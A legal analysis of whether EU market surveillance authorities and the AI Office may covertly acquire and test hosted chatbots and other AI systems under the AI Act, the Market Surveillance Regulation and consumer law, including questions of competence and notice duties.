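Experience will also differ between countries. Latvia's consumer rights centre, one of the national contact points for the AI Act, took part in the CASP work on online surveillance in 2021 and 2022, so its staff have at least had the chance to discuss mystery shopping with colleagues abroad. Italy's cybersecurity agency and Lithuania's communications regulator are not listed as participants in either year, though they may have relevant experience from other work.

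Undercover checks of services may offer AI regulators better lessons than checks of travel adapters, because a hosted chatbot is not delivered as a physical product. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, has coordinated mystery shopping by national authorities since it received that task in 2020. Trained people pose as customers at the seller's premises, by phone or online, and report how the seller treated them. Banking supervisors have been slower to adopt the method. According to the EBA's *The European Banking Authority publishes report on mystery shopping activities*, only a limited number of national authorities had tried it, mainly between 2015 and 2020, and some countries were still discussing whether to give their supervisors the power.

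NMSO's guide accepts that authorities cannot sensibly buy a large industrial machine, and suggests examining it, or a representative part of it, where it stands. That may be at the customer's factory, with the machine sealed so that nobody alters it during the investigation. Some AI systems might call for the same approach, such as one installed on an employer's own computers. The employer would then know about the inspection, though the company that supplied the system might not.

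The Scottish exercise and the CASP projects ended before the AI Act entered into force and did not test AI systems, so they cannot show how test purchases under a cover identity would work for them. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommended in its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* that future revisions of the regulation address the specific characteristics of AI and other digital technologies.

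The AI Office has held the power only since 27 July 2026, so even an active programme would have had little time to produce public results. An authority that had bought access to a chatbot under a cover name would also have good reason to keep the purchase secret while it was still testing, and even the Swedish duty to inform allows for that. The lack of a public announcement would therefore be weak evidence that no authority had tried such a purchase.

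## Does the power reach chatbots and other hosted AI systems?

The power probably reaches chatbots and other hosted AI systems, though the AI Act leaves room for an objection. Three provisions, read together, make a hosted chatbot a product on the EU market that an authority may test remotely. The word "sample" is the difficulty, because a chatbot subscriber receives answers but not the program that produces them.

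### How a chatbot becomes a product on the market

Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems. Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, any reference to a product in that regulation "shall be understood as including all AI systems falling within the scope" of the Act. Point (j) therefore lets an authority acquire samples of AI systems, including under a cover identity.

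The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on how the customer receives it, so the machine can be in the customer's office or the provider's data centre. *Article 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) conclude in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, that Article 74(1) rules out any argument about whether AI systems are products.

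A chatbot also doesn't have to be high-risk for the power to apply, and most are not. Under recital 156 of the Act, the surveillance system for products should apply "in its entirety", and authorities may act against any AI system that presents a risk, even one with no specific requirements to meet.

Market surveillance covers products made available on the EU market. The Market Surveillance Regulation defines making a product available as supplying it commercially, whether paid or free, for "distribution, consumption or use". The word "use" covers hosted services, since a company can supply a chatbot for use without handing over a copy.

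The 2026 amendment confirms that a system hosted by its provider can still be placed on the market. Its ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images applies to providers that place such systems on the market or put them into service. Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains what the ban could require of a provider that keeps "effective control" of its system, for example because customers reach it through a website. This explanation makes sense only if a provider can place a system on the market and still run it.

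Article 74(5) allows authorities to exercise the powers in points (d) and (j) of Article 14(4) "remotely, as appropriate". Point (d) covers unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products.

### What does "remotely" add?

The Act does not define the word. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou tentatively read it as letting an authority use both powers without being in the same country as the company, but they note that no article or recital confirms this. They expect the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, to fill in the details. They do not discuss whether a session with a hosted system counts as a sample, so any answer has to be inferred from the legislation.

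Their reading gives the word "remotely" a purpose in point (d), since an on-site inspection otherwise requires somebody on the site. But the word would add almost nothing to point (j), because an official in Vienna could already order a charger from a shop in Lisbon from her desk.

"Remotely" makes more sense in point (j) if it includes working over a network on a system that stays with the provider. Article 74(12) uses the idea this way when it gives authorities access to the data sets behind high-risk systems through APIs or other tools "enabling remote access". A company could object that the drafters mentioned APIs in paragraph 12 but not in paragraph 5. However, paragraph 12 sets out how providers give access, whereas paragraph 5 only adapts powers that authorities already have, so the drafters had less need to name a technology there.

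There is good reason to think that Article 74(5) includes hosted systems. Point (j) covers inspecting and reverse-engineering a sample as well as acquiring it, and an official can inspect a sample remotely only if it stays somewhere else. The company's better answer is that "remotely" could refer to downloads, since an official who downloads model weights or a phone app acquires the copy from a distance. But she then examines the copy on her own computer, so downloads don't explain how an official could inspect a sample remotely. A court could still treat "remotely" as a clarification that adds little.

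An authority might try to avoid the word "sample" by describing its chatbot session as a remote check under point (d), but it would then lose the cover identity, which appears only in point (j). Inspectors who arrive unannounced still identify themselves. The loss would be explicit for the AI Office, because Article 75a(4), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, requires it to tell the provider the subject matter and purpose of the investigation when it conducts an inspection.

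A company could argue that a covert session is really a remote inspection, so the Office should have announced it. Recital 33 of the 2026 amendment offers some support, because the Office may not use a general power to get around the limits on a related power that the amendment regulates in detail. However, Article 75a(4) regulates inspections under points (d) and (e) and does not mention point (j), and the same recital lets the Office rely on general powers that the amendment has not regulated in detail.

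### A sample that stays with the seller

A company that wanted to exclude covert chatbot tests would first argue from the ordinary meaning of "sample", which is an item taken from a larger stock to be examined elsewhere. A chatbot's customer takes away only text or pictures. The provider may have changed the system by the next day, and then the authority cannot produce the version it tested and the company's expert cannot examine it.

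The company could also cite recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, which explains a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully supplied "at least one individual unit" by the relevant date, it may keep supplying units of the same type and model as long as the design doesn't change. This wording suggests that legislators thought of AI systems as goods supplied in separate copies.

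But the recital also causes a problem for the company. A hosted hiring tool may run as a single installation that serves every customer. If only copies counted as units, its provider would never have put a unit on the market and could not use the grace period, yet nothing in the recital suggests that legislators wanted to exclude such providers. The unit must therefore be either the installation or each customer's access to it. An official with an account has used the installation and has access to it, so she can fairly claim to have a sample either way.

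Under the definition of an AI system, outputs are what the system generates, so a saved conversation is not part of the chatbot. On this reading, the sample is the working system, which the official accesses on the same terms as other customers, and the saved conversation is the evidence she obtains by using it. This fits point (j), which mentions the sample and the evidence separately.

Product authorities already examine some goods without taking them away, such as industrial machines too large to move. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, because a factory visit may rest on the power to make physical checks rather than the power to make test purchases, and because officials cannot seal a chatbot as they can a machine.

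A chatbot can change overnight, but this affects the strength of the evidence more than the right to collect it. A charger factory may also switch to a cheaper part the week after an authority's purchase, and the test still shows what was on sale before. The chatbot case is harder because the authority has no unit to test again. That is a reason to record the session carefully, and a court may give the result less weight, but it does not mean the official lacked the power to open the account.

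The narrow reading would also be easy to exploit. A company that offered a chatbot for download could escape covert testing by moving the chatbot to its own servers, and its customers would notice little difference.

For these reasons, access to a hosted system is more likely than not to count as a sample. No ruling settles the matter. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had referred a question about the Market Surveillance Regulation to the Court of Justice since the regulation began to apply in July 2021.

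If a court took the narrow view, authorities would keep the power for systems that customers can download. They could also use conversations that members of the public had saved and sent in, because Article 14(5) lets them rely on information in any format. But they would lose the clear legal basis for officials to conceal their identity when testing hosted systems. This would matter most in countries such as Sweden, where food inspectors needed a statute before they could buy anonymously.

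### Inspecting and reverse-engineering from outside

"Inspect" is easier to apply. The official can read the notices shown at sign-up, ask the chatbot whether she is talking to a person, and check a generated picture for a marking that it is artificial. If the service has a phone app, she can also examine the app's files, though these usually contain little of the system that writes the answers.

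The official can reverse-engineer a hosted system only through its responses, an approach engineers call black-box testing. She could send a hiring tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age, and see whether the ranking changes. With a chatbot, she could vary the wording of a prohibited request step by step to find where refusals begin.

Testing a chatbot reveals less than opening up a charger does. The official can show that the chatbot refuses one wording and accepts another, but she usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Lilian Edwards, whom Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite, warned that authorities used to product safety law might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. An official would do so if she treated one bad answer as a fixed defect, like a missing screw, because the chatbot may answer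 differently the next time.

In one respect, though, a live session shows more of the product than a copy of the weights would. The safeguards listed in recital 12 of the 2026 amendment include refusal training, which shapes the model itself, and filters and guardrails that operate while the customer uses the system. A provider can run the filters and guardrails separately from the model, so an authority with only the weights would miss them, although they determine what the customer receives.

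The Act also suggests a limit on reverse-engineering. Under Article 74(13), an authority may see the source code of a high-risk system only after a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted testing based on the provider's own material or found it insufficient. An official who used a customer account to extract the code would bypass those conditions. Article 74(12) and (13) give no access to the data sets or source code of a chatbot that is not high-risk, so the authority depends more on what it can learn from outside.

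### Meeting a system without acquiring it

People often deal with AI systems that they have not acquired. For example, a job applicant whose CV goes through a ranking program is not the program's customer. To acquire a sample, an official would have to pose as an employer and subscribe to the program. If she applied for a job under a false name instead, the program would rank her CV but she would acquire nothing, so point (j) would be a weak basis for the deception.

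It is less clear whether the power reaches a chatbot on a shop's website. The software company supplied the system to the shop, and the shop lets visitors use it. This could count as a free supply for use in the course of business, or the shop could be merely using the system to serve its customers. The dispute may have little practical effect, because these chatbots often answer without asking for a name, in which case the official would not need a cover identity.

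Authorities cannot make test purchases of systems that a company builds only for its own use. A bank's internal credit-scoring program can fall under the AI Act, because a provider that starts using its own system is putting it into service. But nobody can buy the program, so an authority has to ask the bank for access.

### Services not aimed at the EU

Under Article 6 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, a product offered for sale online counts as made available on the EU market if the offer targets end users in the EU, meaning that the company directs its activities to a member state "by any means". An offer does not meet this test just because people in the EU can open the website. End users include businesses as well as consumers. Under recital 15, authorities should decide case by case, considering where the seller will deliver, which languages it uses and how customers can pay.

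These factors need some adjustment for chatbots. Nothing is delivered, so the nearest equivalent to delivery in the EU is whether the company accepts users who give an address there. The languages a chatbot answers in prove little, because a model may write passable Finnish even if its maker never considered Finland. Menus or terms of service in Finnish would be better evidence, as would prices in euros, advertising in a member state or a privacy notice for European users.

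Suppose an American company offers a chatbot in English, charges in dollars and blocks visitors from Europe. An official who gets in by routing her connection through New York has shown that the block is weak, but she has hardly shown that the company was seeking European customers. If the company accepts her Belgian address and bills her in euros, its offer is much more likely to target the EU.

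Article 2 of the AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are located, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act also covers some foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. It is doubtful whether point (j) lets an official covertly test such a system if the provider has never targeted EU customers, because Article 74(1) brings the system within the surveillance rules but does not expressly remove the targeting test.

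Article 6 refers to products "offered for sale", which a free chatbot is not. However, the general definition of "making available" covers free supply, and the factors in recital 15 remain a sensible guide.

### The consumer-law route

Consumer law offers a second basis for testing chatbots, and it avoids the argument about samples. Article 9(3)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), which may have served as a model for point (j), lets consumer authorities make undercover purchases of services as well as goods and "inspect, observe, study, disassemble or test" what they bought. A chatbot subscription easily qualifies as a service, and officials can observe and test it without taking possession of anything.

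A company could argue against an AI authority that the legislators deliberately left out services, because they wrote "goods or services" in 2017 but gave product authorities only "product samples" in 2019. The omission probably was deliberate, since the 2019 regulation concerned manufactured products and had no reason to cover services. But the AI Act later changed what "product" means when the regulation applies to AI, so the omission is better evidence of what the law covered in 2019 than of how it applies to chatbots now.

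The consumer power applies only to cross-border breaches of the EU consumer laws listed in the regulation's annex, such as the rules against misleading commercial practices. A breach is cross-border if, for example, it harms consumers in a member state other than the one where the trader is established or the conduct took place, or if the same trader uses the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. National law may allow test purchases in domestic cases, but the regulation does not require it.

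Suppose a companion chatbot run from Ireland promises subscribers unlimited messages but cuts them off after fifty. If German subscribers lose money, a German consumer official could subscribe under a cover identity, count her messages and save the advertisement. She would not have to show that she had acquired a sample of an AI system. She could not use this power to investigate a breach of only the AI Act, because the Act had not amended the consumer regulation by September 2025. The power would also not cover a hiring tool sold to employers, since employers are not consumers.

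The European Parliament and Council also allowed an arrangement that is not in point (j). Where national law permits, a consumer authority can instruct a designated body with a legitimate interest in stopping the breach to gather information on its behalf. A consumer organisation that already compares chatbots could therefore make the purchase.

The route has practical weaknesses. A report on the regulation, available on EU Monitor, lists shortcomings including unequal enforcement capacity between countries, lengthy procedures and difficulty dealing with traders outside the EU. Many chatbots come from American companies, though a company with an EU subsidiary is easier to pursue than an anonymous web shop.

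AI and consumer authorities might not be able to share evidence freely. Article 14(5) would let an AI authority accept a consumer authority's records, but the consumer authority would first have to check its own confidentiality rules. In the other direction, Article 75a(8) of the AI Act restricts the use of information that the AI Office collects under that article to the purposes of the Act. If a chatbot may breach both sets of rules, it is safer for each authority to open its own account with the service.

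### Platform and cybersecurity law

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, overlaps with the AI Act when a chatbot is part of a very large platform or itself qualifies as a very large search engine. Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment describes the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system as the platform's own risk assessment, mitigation measures and audits. This process is largely disclosed to the platform, which writes the risk assessment and knows about the audit.

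Under the recital, the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, so an undercover purchase remains possible. It could test whether a safeguard described in the platform's assessment works for an ordinary user. But under the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials who found a breach of platform rules during an AI Act purchase would therefore need the company's agreement before colleagues could use the evidence to enforce those rules.

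The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, is designed more like the AI Act. Article 52(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 CRA*, applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to "products with digital elements", including the power in point (j). For example, an official could buy an internet-connected baby monitor under a cover identity and look for security holes. These enforcement rules apply from 11 December 2027.

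Article 74(5) of the AI Act specifies that authorities may use the sample power remotely. Article 52 has no such provision, although both laws cover software. This difference modestly supports the view that "remotely" refers to systems that stay with the provider. The support would be stronger if there were evidence that the drafters had compared the two texts.

Some products will fall under both laws. For a high-risk AI system, Article 52(14) also puts the AI Act authority in charge of cybersecurity surveillance. One purchase could then serve both investigations, provided the official planned tests for both before placing the order.

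### Free accounts and the payment problem

Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, it does not matter whether an account is free, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract subscribers clearly meets that condition, while a student who puts a homemade chatbot online for friends probably does not.

The consumer cooperation regulation is harder to apply to free services because it refers to a "purchase", whereas point (j) also covers free samples. However, EU consumer law has moved towards treating personal data as a form of payment. According to the Council of the EU, a reform extended the Consumer Rights Directive to "free" digital services for which people provide personal data. This supports the argument that opening a free account can be a test purchase, but the reform did not change the wording of the cooperation regulation.

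Free accounts also avoid a practical problem with payment. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, reported that Dutch authorities had the power to make covert test purchases but could not use it in practice for online payments or for accounts that require bank details. EU rules on money transfers require payment companies to send information about the payer with the money, and anti-money-laundering rules require that information to be correct. The transfer rules contained no exception for authorities, so the seller could find out who was buying.

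The ministry had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and outside buyers, but found no permanent solution. Commission officials had suggested false passports or identity cards, which it considered neither proportionate nor feasible. The ministry asked for a change to the transfer rules instead. A newer regulation was already due to replace those rules, so the letter does not show whether Dutch authorities still have the problem.

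For a chatbot with a free version, an official can avoid all this by registering with an e-mail address, as long as the service doesn't ask for bank details. But she will then see only what free users get, and paying customers may receive a different model or looser limits. Business systems such as hiring tools may have no free version, so an authority that can only use free accounts will be able to test less than the law allows.

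## Who may make the purchase, a national authority or the AI Office?

Before an official opens an account under a cover identity, she has to know whether her authority supervises the provider. For chatbots, this now depends mostly on who made the underlying model. The AI Office is the supervisor if the same company made both the model and the chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a company that built its chatbot on someone else's model.

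### Which authority supervises which system

Article 75(1) of the AI Act, as amended by the adopted text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for an AI system if its provider, or another company in the same undertaking, developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. The AI Office is also exclusively competent for any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities may not supervise these systems in parallel.

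Some systems stay with national authorities even if the provider made the model:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, such as medical devices and lifts
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6)
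- systems for the administration of justice

The reference to Article 74(6) is awkward because that provision concerns high-risk systems in financial services, as Ireland noted in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of member states' remarks on a draft of the amendment. The reference presumably qualifies only the words "financial institutions", since otherwise the exception would hardly ever apply to the police. On that reading, the national financial supervisor would still supervise a credit-scoring program that a bank built on its own model. The AI Office would supervise a help chatbot built by the same bank on the same model, since the chatbot probably isn't high-risk.

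The exceptions apply only to systems whose provider also made the model. The rule for very large platforms has no exceptions, so under its wording the AI Office would supervise even a medical product that was part of such a platform.

Under a separate rule, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

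| System | Who supervises the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company made the model and the chatbot |
| A bank's chatbot built on another company's model | National authority | The bank did not make the model |
| A hiring tool from a model maker | AI Office | Hiring is not among the exceptions |
| A hiring tool from a software firm that uses another company's model | National authority | The software firm did not make the model |
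| An assistant inside a designated very large platform | AI Office | It does not matter who made the model |
| A medical device with AI, outside such a platform | National authority | Annex I covers medical devices, even if a model maker built this one |
| A system that an EU institution built for its own staff | European Data Protection Supervisor | This body takes the place of national authorities for EU institutions |

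The two hiring tools may look identical to an employer. An official who poses as an employer and subscribes to the model maker's tool is testing the provider, so she should work for the AI Office. The real employers that use the tool are deployers, and a national authority checks whether they use it properly.

The supervisor of the bank's chatbot would also change if the bank bought the chatbot ready-made from the model maker. The AI Office would then supervise the model maker as the provider, and a national authority would supervise the bank as a deployer.

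Supervision can be split in a similar way when an assistant is offered on a very large platform. If an outside company provides the assistant under its own name, the AI Office supervises that company, but the national authority still supervises the platform because it is an unrelated deployer. This split is in tension with the aim of coherent supervision of such platforms in recital 32, but it follows from the wording of the deployer rule.

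Recital 31 excludes from the AI Office's remit any system that EU institutions place on the market, put into service or use. The more plausible reading is that the European Data Protection Supervisor checks how an institution uses a system, while the AI Office still supervises the company that sells it. Under a literal reading, the AI Office would lose supervision of a popular chatbot as soon as one Commission department subscribed to it.

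### What the official cannot see from outside

A customer often cannot tell whose model produces a chatbot's answers. The official can read the terms of service and the company's announcements, but some companies do not name their supplier. If she asks the company, it may guess that an authority is interested. She could instead ask the AI Office, which also supervises the model makers and may know which companies build on their models.

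The supervisor can also change while the product looks the same. If a software firm replaces its own model with a rented one, supervision of its hiring tool moves from the AI Office to a national authority. Germany objected to this during the negotiations because responsibility would depend on who developed the model rather than on the risk of the system. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office's role to cases with cross-border aspects, but the legislators adopted neither country's position.

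It can also be hard to tell whether two companies are part of the same "undertaking". The Czech Republic and Italy complained that the term was unclear, and Italy suggested considering "group" instead. The final Article 75 still uses "undertaking" without defining it. In EU competition law the word means an economic unit that can include several companies, so a chatbot firm and the model maker that wholly owns it would clearly be one undertaking. If the model maker owned only 40% of the chatbot firm, it would depend on how much control the model maker had. An official may be unable to establish that without asking.

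Designation under the Digital Services Act is easier to check. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU counts as very large, but for Article 75(1) the Commission must also have designated it. The Commission publishes a list of designated services, and an authority should consult it on the day of the purchase and keep a copy.

The AI Office already supervises a model maker's own chatbot, so designation by the Commission would not change the supervisor. If a search chatbot runs on another company's model, a national authority supervises the chatbot until the Commission designates it, and the AI Office supervises it from then on.

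If an authority misjudges these facts, the company can argue that the wrong body made the purchase. Before buying, the official could write a short note of what she knows about the model, the owner and the designation list. The note would show that she had grounds to think her authority was competent, but it could not give the authority competence it lacked.

### How the AI Office got the power

The Commission's original proposal did not settle whether the AI Office could buy under a cover identity. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a 12 February draft showing the proposal alongside later changes, includes a recital on defining which Article 14 powers the AI Office should have. The Commission would have defined these in an implementing act, a detailed measure it adopts itself, and could have left out the power to use a cover identity.

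The member states wrote the powers into the regulation instead. Their February draft gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority "save where" the amendment itself regulated the relevant type of power. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March, kept that limit but referred specifically to Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Austria had asked for this reference because that regulation also gives the Commission other tasks, which Austria wanted to keep separate from the AI Office's supervisory work.

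The final Article 75a(1) gives the AI Office "all the powers" in Article 14(4), without the "save where" limit. These include point (j), so the AI Office can acquire samples under a cover identity. Unlike a national authority, it needs no national law to confer the power. National conditions such as Sweden's do not bind the AI Office when it makes the purchase itself. It must still respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the general EU requirement of proportionality.

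If the AI Office makes the purchase, the buyer is legally the Commission, because any reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the AI Office finds a breach, it may recover from the company all the costs of its work on that breach, including staff and technical resources. National authorities can do so only if their country allows it.

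Recital 33 keeps a weaker form of the "save where" limit by barring the AI Office from using a general power to get around the limits on a related power that the amendment regulates in detail. The February and March drafts show that the legislators had a binding version of this idea but left it out of the article. A company that accuses the AI Office of circumvention would therefore rely mainly on a recital rather than a binding rule.

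### Buy first, investigate later

Under Article 75a(2), the AI Office may open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must notify the operator when it does. But it may use its powers "even before" opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The article does not require reasonable grounds at this earlier stage, so the Office can use what it finds through a test purchase as grounds for the investigation.

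The AI Office should therefore finish its undercover purchases before it opens the case. Once a chatbot provider knows about an investigation, it may tighten its filters for everyone. Customers would benefit, but the AI Office could no longer observe the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Article 75a does not forbid undercover purchases after the notification, and it does not require the AI Office to list its methods in the notice. The AI Office could still use a later purchase to check whether a promised correction works for ordinary subscribers.

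The draft that Austria commented on already let the AI Office act before an investigation began, so Austria overstated the problem when it argued that a duty to inform the operator was incompatible with the powers in Article 14(4), points (d), (e) and (j). But delaying the investigation also carries some risk. If the AI Office tested a chatbot for a year, assembled a complete case and only then opened an investigation, the provider could say that the real investigation had started long before. Article 75a sets no deadline for opening one, but the provider's complaint would be more persuasive the longer the AI Office waited.

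Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office may order an operator to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance, and to give access to its system with explanations. After an undercover test, it could use this power to make the provider keep the session logs and the settings in force that week, then compare them with what the official saw. The Czech Republic wanted all market surveillance authorities to have the power to order retention, but Article 75a(6) gives it only to the AI Office. Austria considered such a power unnecessary because it thought existing law already provided it.

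### Does the AI Office have to announce itself?

The strongest argument against letting the AI Office make the purchase comes from Article 75a(4), which regulates "remote or on-site inspections". When the AI Office conducts an inspection, it must tell the provider the subject matter and purpose of the investigation, the possible fines and the right to have the Court of Justice review the decision. If testing a chatbot over the internet counts as a remote inspection, the AI Office's officials cannot do it undercover.

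An official at the AI Office might subscribe to a companion chatbot as a private customer to test whether it discloses that it is a machine. If the provider later learned who she was, its lawyers could argue that she had carried out a remote inspection under point (d) of Article 14(4), so the AI Office should have informed the provider. The AI Office could reply that she had acquired and examined a sample under point (j), to which Article 75a(4) does not apply.

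The lawyers can first point out that Article 75a(4) bases remote inspections partly on Article 74(5), which allows authorities to use the powers in both points (d) and (j) remotely. They can add that point (d) includes physical checks of products, and that checking a hosted chatbot remotely almost has to mean using it over a network, as the official did.

The lawyers' best argument is that point (j) provides for a cover identity when acquiring a sample but not when inspecting it. The official acquired her subscription in a few minutes and spent the four evenings inspecting, so the lawyers can say that her cover should have ended once the account was open.

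The AI Office can answer that "inspect" means different things in the two provisions. In point (j) an authority inspects a sample it has obtained, whereas in Article 75a(4) it inspects a company. Inspectors acting under Article 75a(4) may enter premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The required notice suits such an inspection, because staff who have to answer questions should know its purpose and the fines for misleading answers. An official who subscribes under a cover identity demands nothing from the provider's staff and has no decision to show them that a court could review.

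The cross-reference to Article 74(5) also makes sense without point (j). Point (d) covers on-site inspections, so the legislators needed Article 74(5) to let the AI Office conduct them remotely. Recital 33 also supports the AI Office, since it lists requests for information and on-site inspections among the powers the amendment regulates but does not mention samples.

The negotiations offer some further support for the AI Office. Austria proposed that the paragraph on inspections refer to points (d), (e) and (j), which would have put samples and inspections in the same paragraph. The legislators had this text before them, but the final version refers only to points (d) and (e). This is only modest evidence of what they wanted, because the published drafts give no reason and Austria was trying to shorten the paragraph rather than extend the duty to inform.

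Austria's proposals were also inconsistent on this point. For another paragraph, on when national authorities should receive copies of the AI Office's requests and decisions, Austria listed points (d) to (i) and (k) but not (j), so in that paragraph it treated sampling differently from inspection.

The strongest argument for the AI Office is practical. If every test over a network were an inspection, Article 75a(4) would require the Office to inform the provider even when an official tried a free chatbot on a public website, which anyone else could do without alerting the company. Using her real name or no name would not satisfy that duty. The Office could also rarely use its cover-identity power, because most of the chatbots it supervises run on their providers' computers. Courts generally avoid a reading that deprives a provision of its practical effect.

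The legislators deliberately placed stricter limits on the AI Office than on national authorities for inspections, and recital 33 describes some of the new provisions as constraining. The lawyers could reply that the legislators meant to limit point (j) too, but that does not explain why they would grant it without reservation in one paragraph and make it nearly useless for hosted systems three paragraphs later.

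The AI Office therefore has the better argument, provided that access to a hosted system counts as a sample. If a court decided otherwise, the AI Office could not rely on point (j) for the session and would have to use point (d), which carries a duty to inform. A national authority that tested a bank's chatbot would face the dispute about samples but not the one about notice, because Article 75a(4) applies only to the AI Office.

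The official can reduce the risk by doing only what a customer can do. She is examining what she bought when she varies her questions and reads the chatbot's answers, but finding a way into the provider's internal records and copying them looks much more like an inspection and may also break other laws. The AI Office should also record before the purchase that it is acting under point (j).

### How the rules on inspections became stricter

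The dispute arose partly from late changes to the text. In February and March the member states' drafts allowed "remote or on-site inspections, announced or unannounced". Only decisions ordering on-site inspections had to state the subject matter and purpose of the inspection. Under those drafts, an official who tested a chatbot from her desk would not have had to inform anyone, even if a court had called the test an inspection.

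The final Article 75a(4) no longer contains the words "announced or unannounced", and the duty to inform the provider also covers remote inspections. Before it inspects, the AI Office must also tell the authority of the member state where the operator or its legal representative is located. There is no similar requirement for samples, so the AI Office can buy a subscription from a company in Ireland without telling the Irish authority.

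Surprise visits remain possible. The AI Office must inform the national authority "prior to" an inspection but the provider "when conducting" it, so officials can apparently wait until they arrive to tell the provider. This does not help with a covert test of a chatbot, because an official who identifies herself as she logs in loses her cover before she asks anything.

Some of the later changes widened the AI Office's powers. The final text lets its officials seal premises and records, which the February and March drafts did not include among the inspection powers. It also omits the "save where" limit, which the companion chatbot's lawyers could have cited as a binding provision.

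### A national authority acting for the AI Office

The AI Office can ask a national authority to make the purchase. Under Article 75a(5), the authority may carry out "any investigation, inspection or other fact-finding measure" in its own territory on the AI Office's behalf. The phrase is broad enough to include an undercover purchase.

Having a national authority make the purchase would be useful where local details matter. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Latvian, and a Latvian official is better placed to write natural questions in Latvian. The official may also have a local phone number for registration, and the authority may already have a payment card that does not reveal its name.

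National officials use their powers under national law, even when they act for the AI Office. A Swedish authority would need a Swedish provision that covered AI systems, and if that provision followed the usual Swedish pattern, the authority would have to inform the company after the purchase. The AI Office would need to agree on the timing of this notice, because it could expose purchases the Office was still making elsewhere. In a country that requires a judge to approve undercover purchases, the national official would need that approval even though the AI Office could have made the purchase without it.

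The words "in its own territory" are hard to apply to a hosted service, because the official may be in Stockholm, the provider in Dublin and the computers in the United States. The most sensible reading is that she acts in Sweden if she subscribes from Sweden, as a customer there, to a service offered to people there. The argument for this would be weaker if she pretended to be in Spain.

Sweden wanted national authorities to be able to refuse a request from the AI Office that would seriously disrupt their own work, as they can under the Market Surveillance Regulation. Malta wanted the AI Office to ask only if the nature or scale of the case justified it and there was reason to suspect a breach. Ireland asked how such requests would affect authorities that are independent by law. Article 75a(5) contains neither Sweden's right of refusal nor Malta's conditions. Its wording that a national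 authority "may" act suggests a choice, but Article 75(1b) obliges authorities to give the AI Office "the necessary assistance". An authority that declined to buy a chatbot subscription at the AI Office's request would probably have to explain why its help was not necessary.

The AI Office should not use a national authority merely to avoid the duty in Article 75a(4). If it asked Danish officials to conduct a test only because it expected a court to treat its own test as an inspection, the provider could cite recital 33, which forbids the AI Office from switching between its powers for that purpose. The provider's argument would be much weaker if the AI Office had asked Danish officials because it wanted the test done in Danish.

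### Outside experts

Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors, as well as specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree. The experts help with monitoring and contribute technical knowledge. A university laboratory could write test questions that sound like an ordinary user's, or assess whether an answer about medicines was dangerous.

It is less clear that the laboratory could make the purchase. The paragraph allows experts to assist the AI Office, but it does not give them the AI Office's powers, and it has no equivalent of the consumer-law rule on instructing outside bodies. It would be safer for an official to open the account and ask the questions, with the expert advising. If the laboratory subscribed under its own name at the AI Office's request, it would not be lying about its identity, but the provider would still not know that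 it was working for the AI Office.

The AI Office must share information from this monitoring with the relevant national authorities, sharing that Spain had called "highly desirable". The duty covers information "obtained as a result", so the AI Office apparently does not have to share its plans or cover names beforehand.

### When a national authority suspects a model maker

A national authority may receive complaints about a chatbot that the AI Office supervises. For example, parents in Portugal might report that a model maker's chatbot gives their children sexual images. The Portuguese authority cannot take over the case, but under Article 75(2a) it can ask the AI Office to assess it. The February and March drafts of Article 75 did not contain this procedure. Slovakia had asked that national authorities be able to raise concerns on their own initiative, not only when the AI Office consulted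 them.

The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact. The request must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the authority's suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must say whether it will use its powers and, if not, explain why. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome, without disclosing confidential information.

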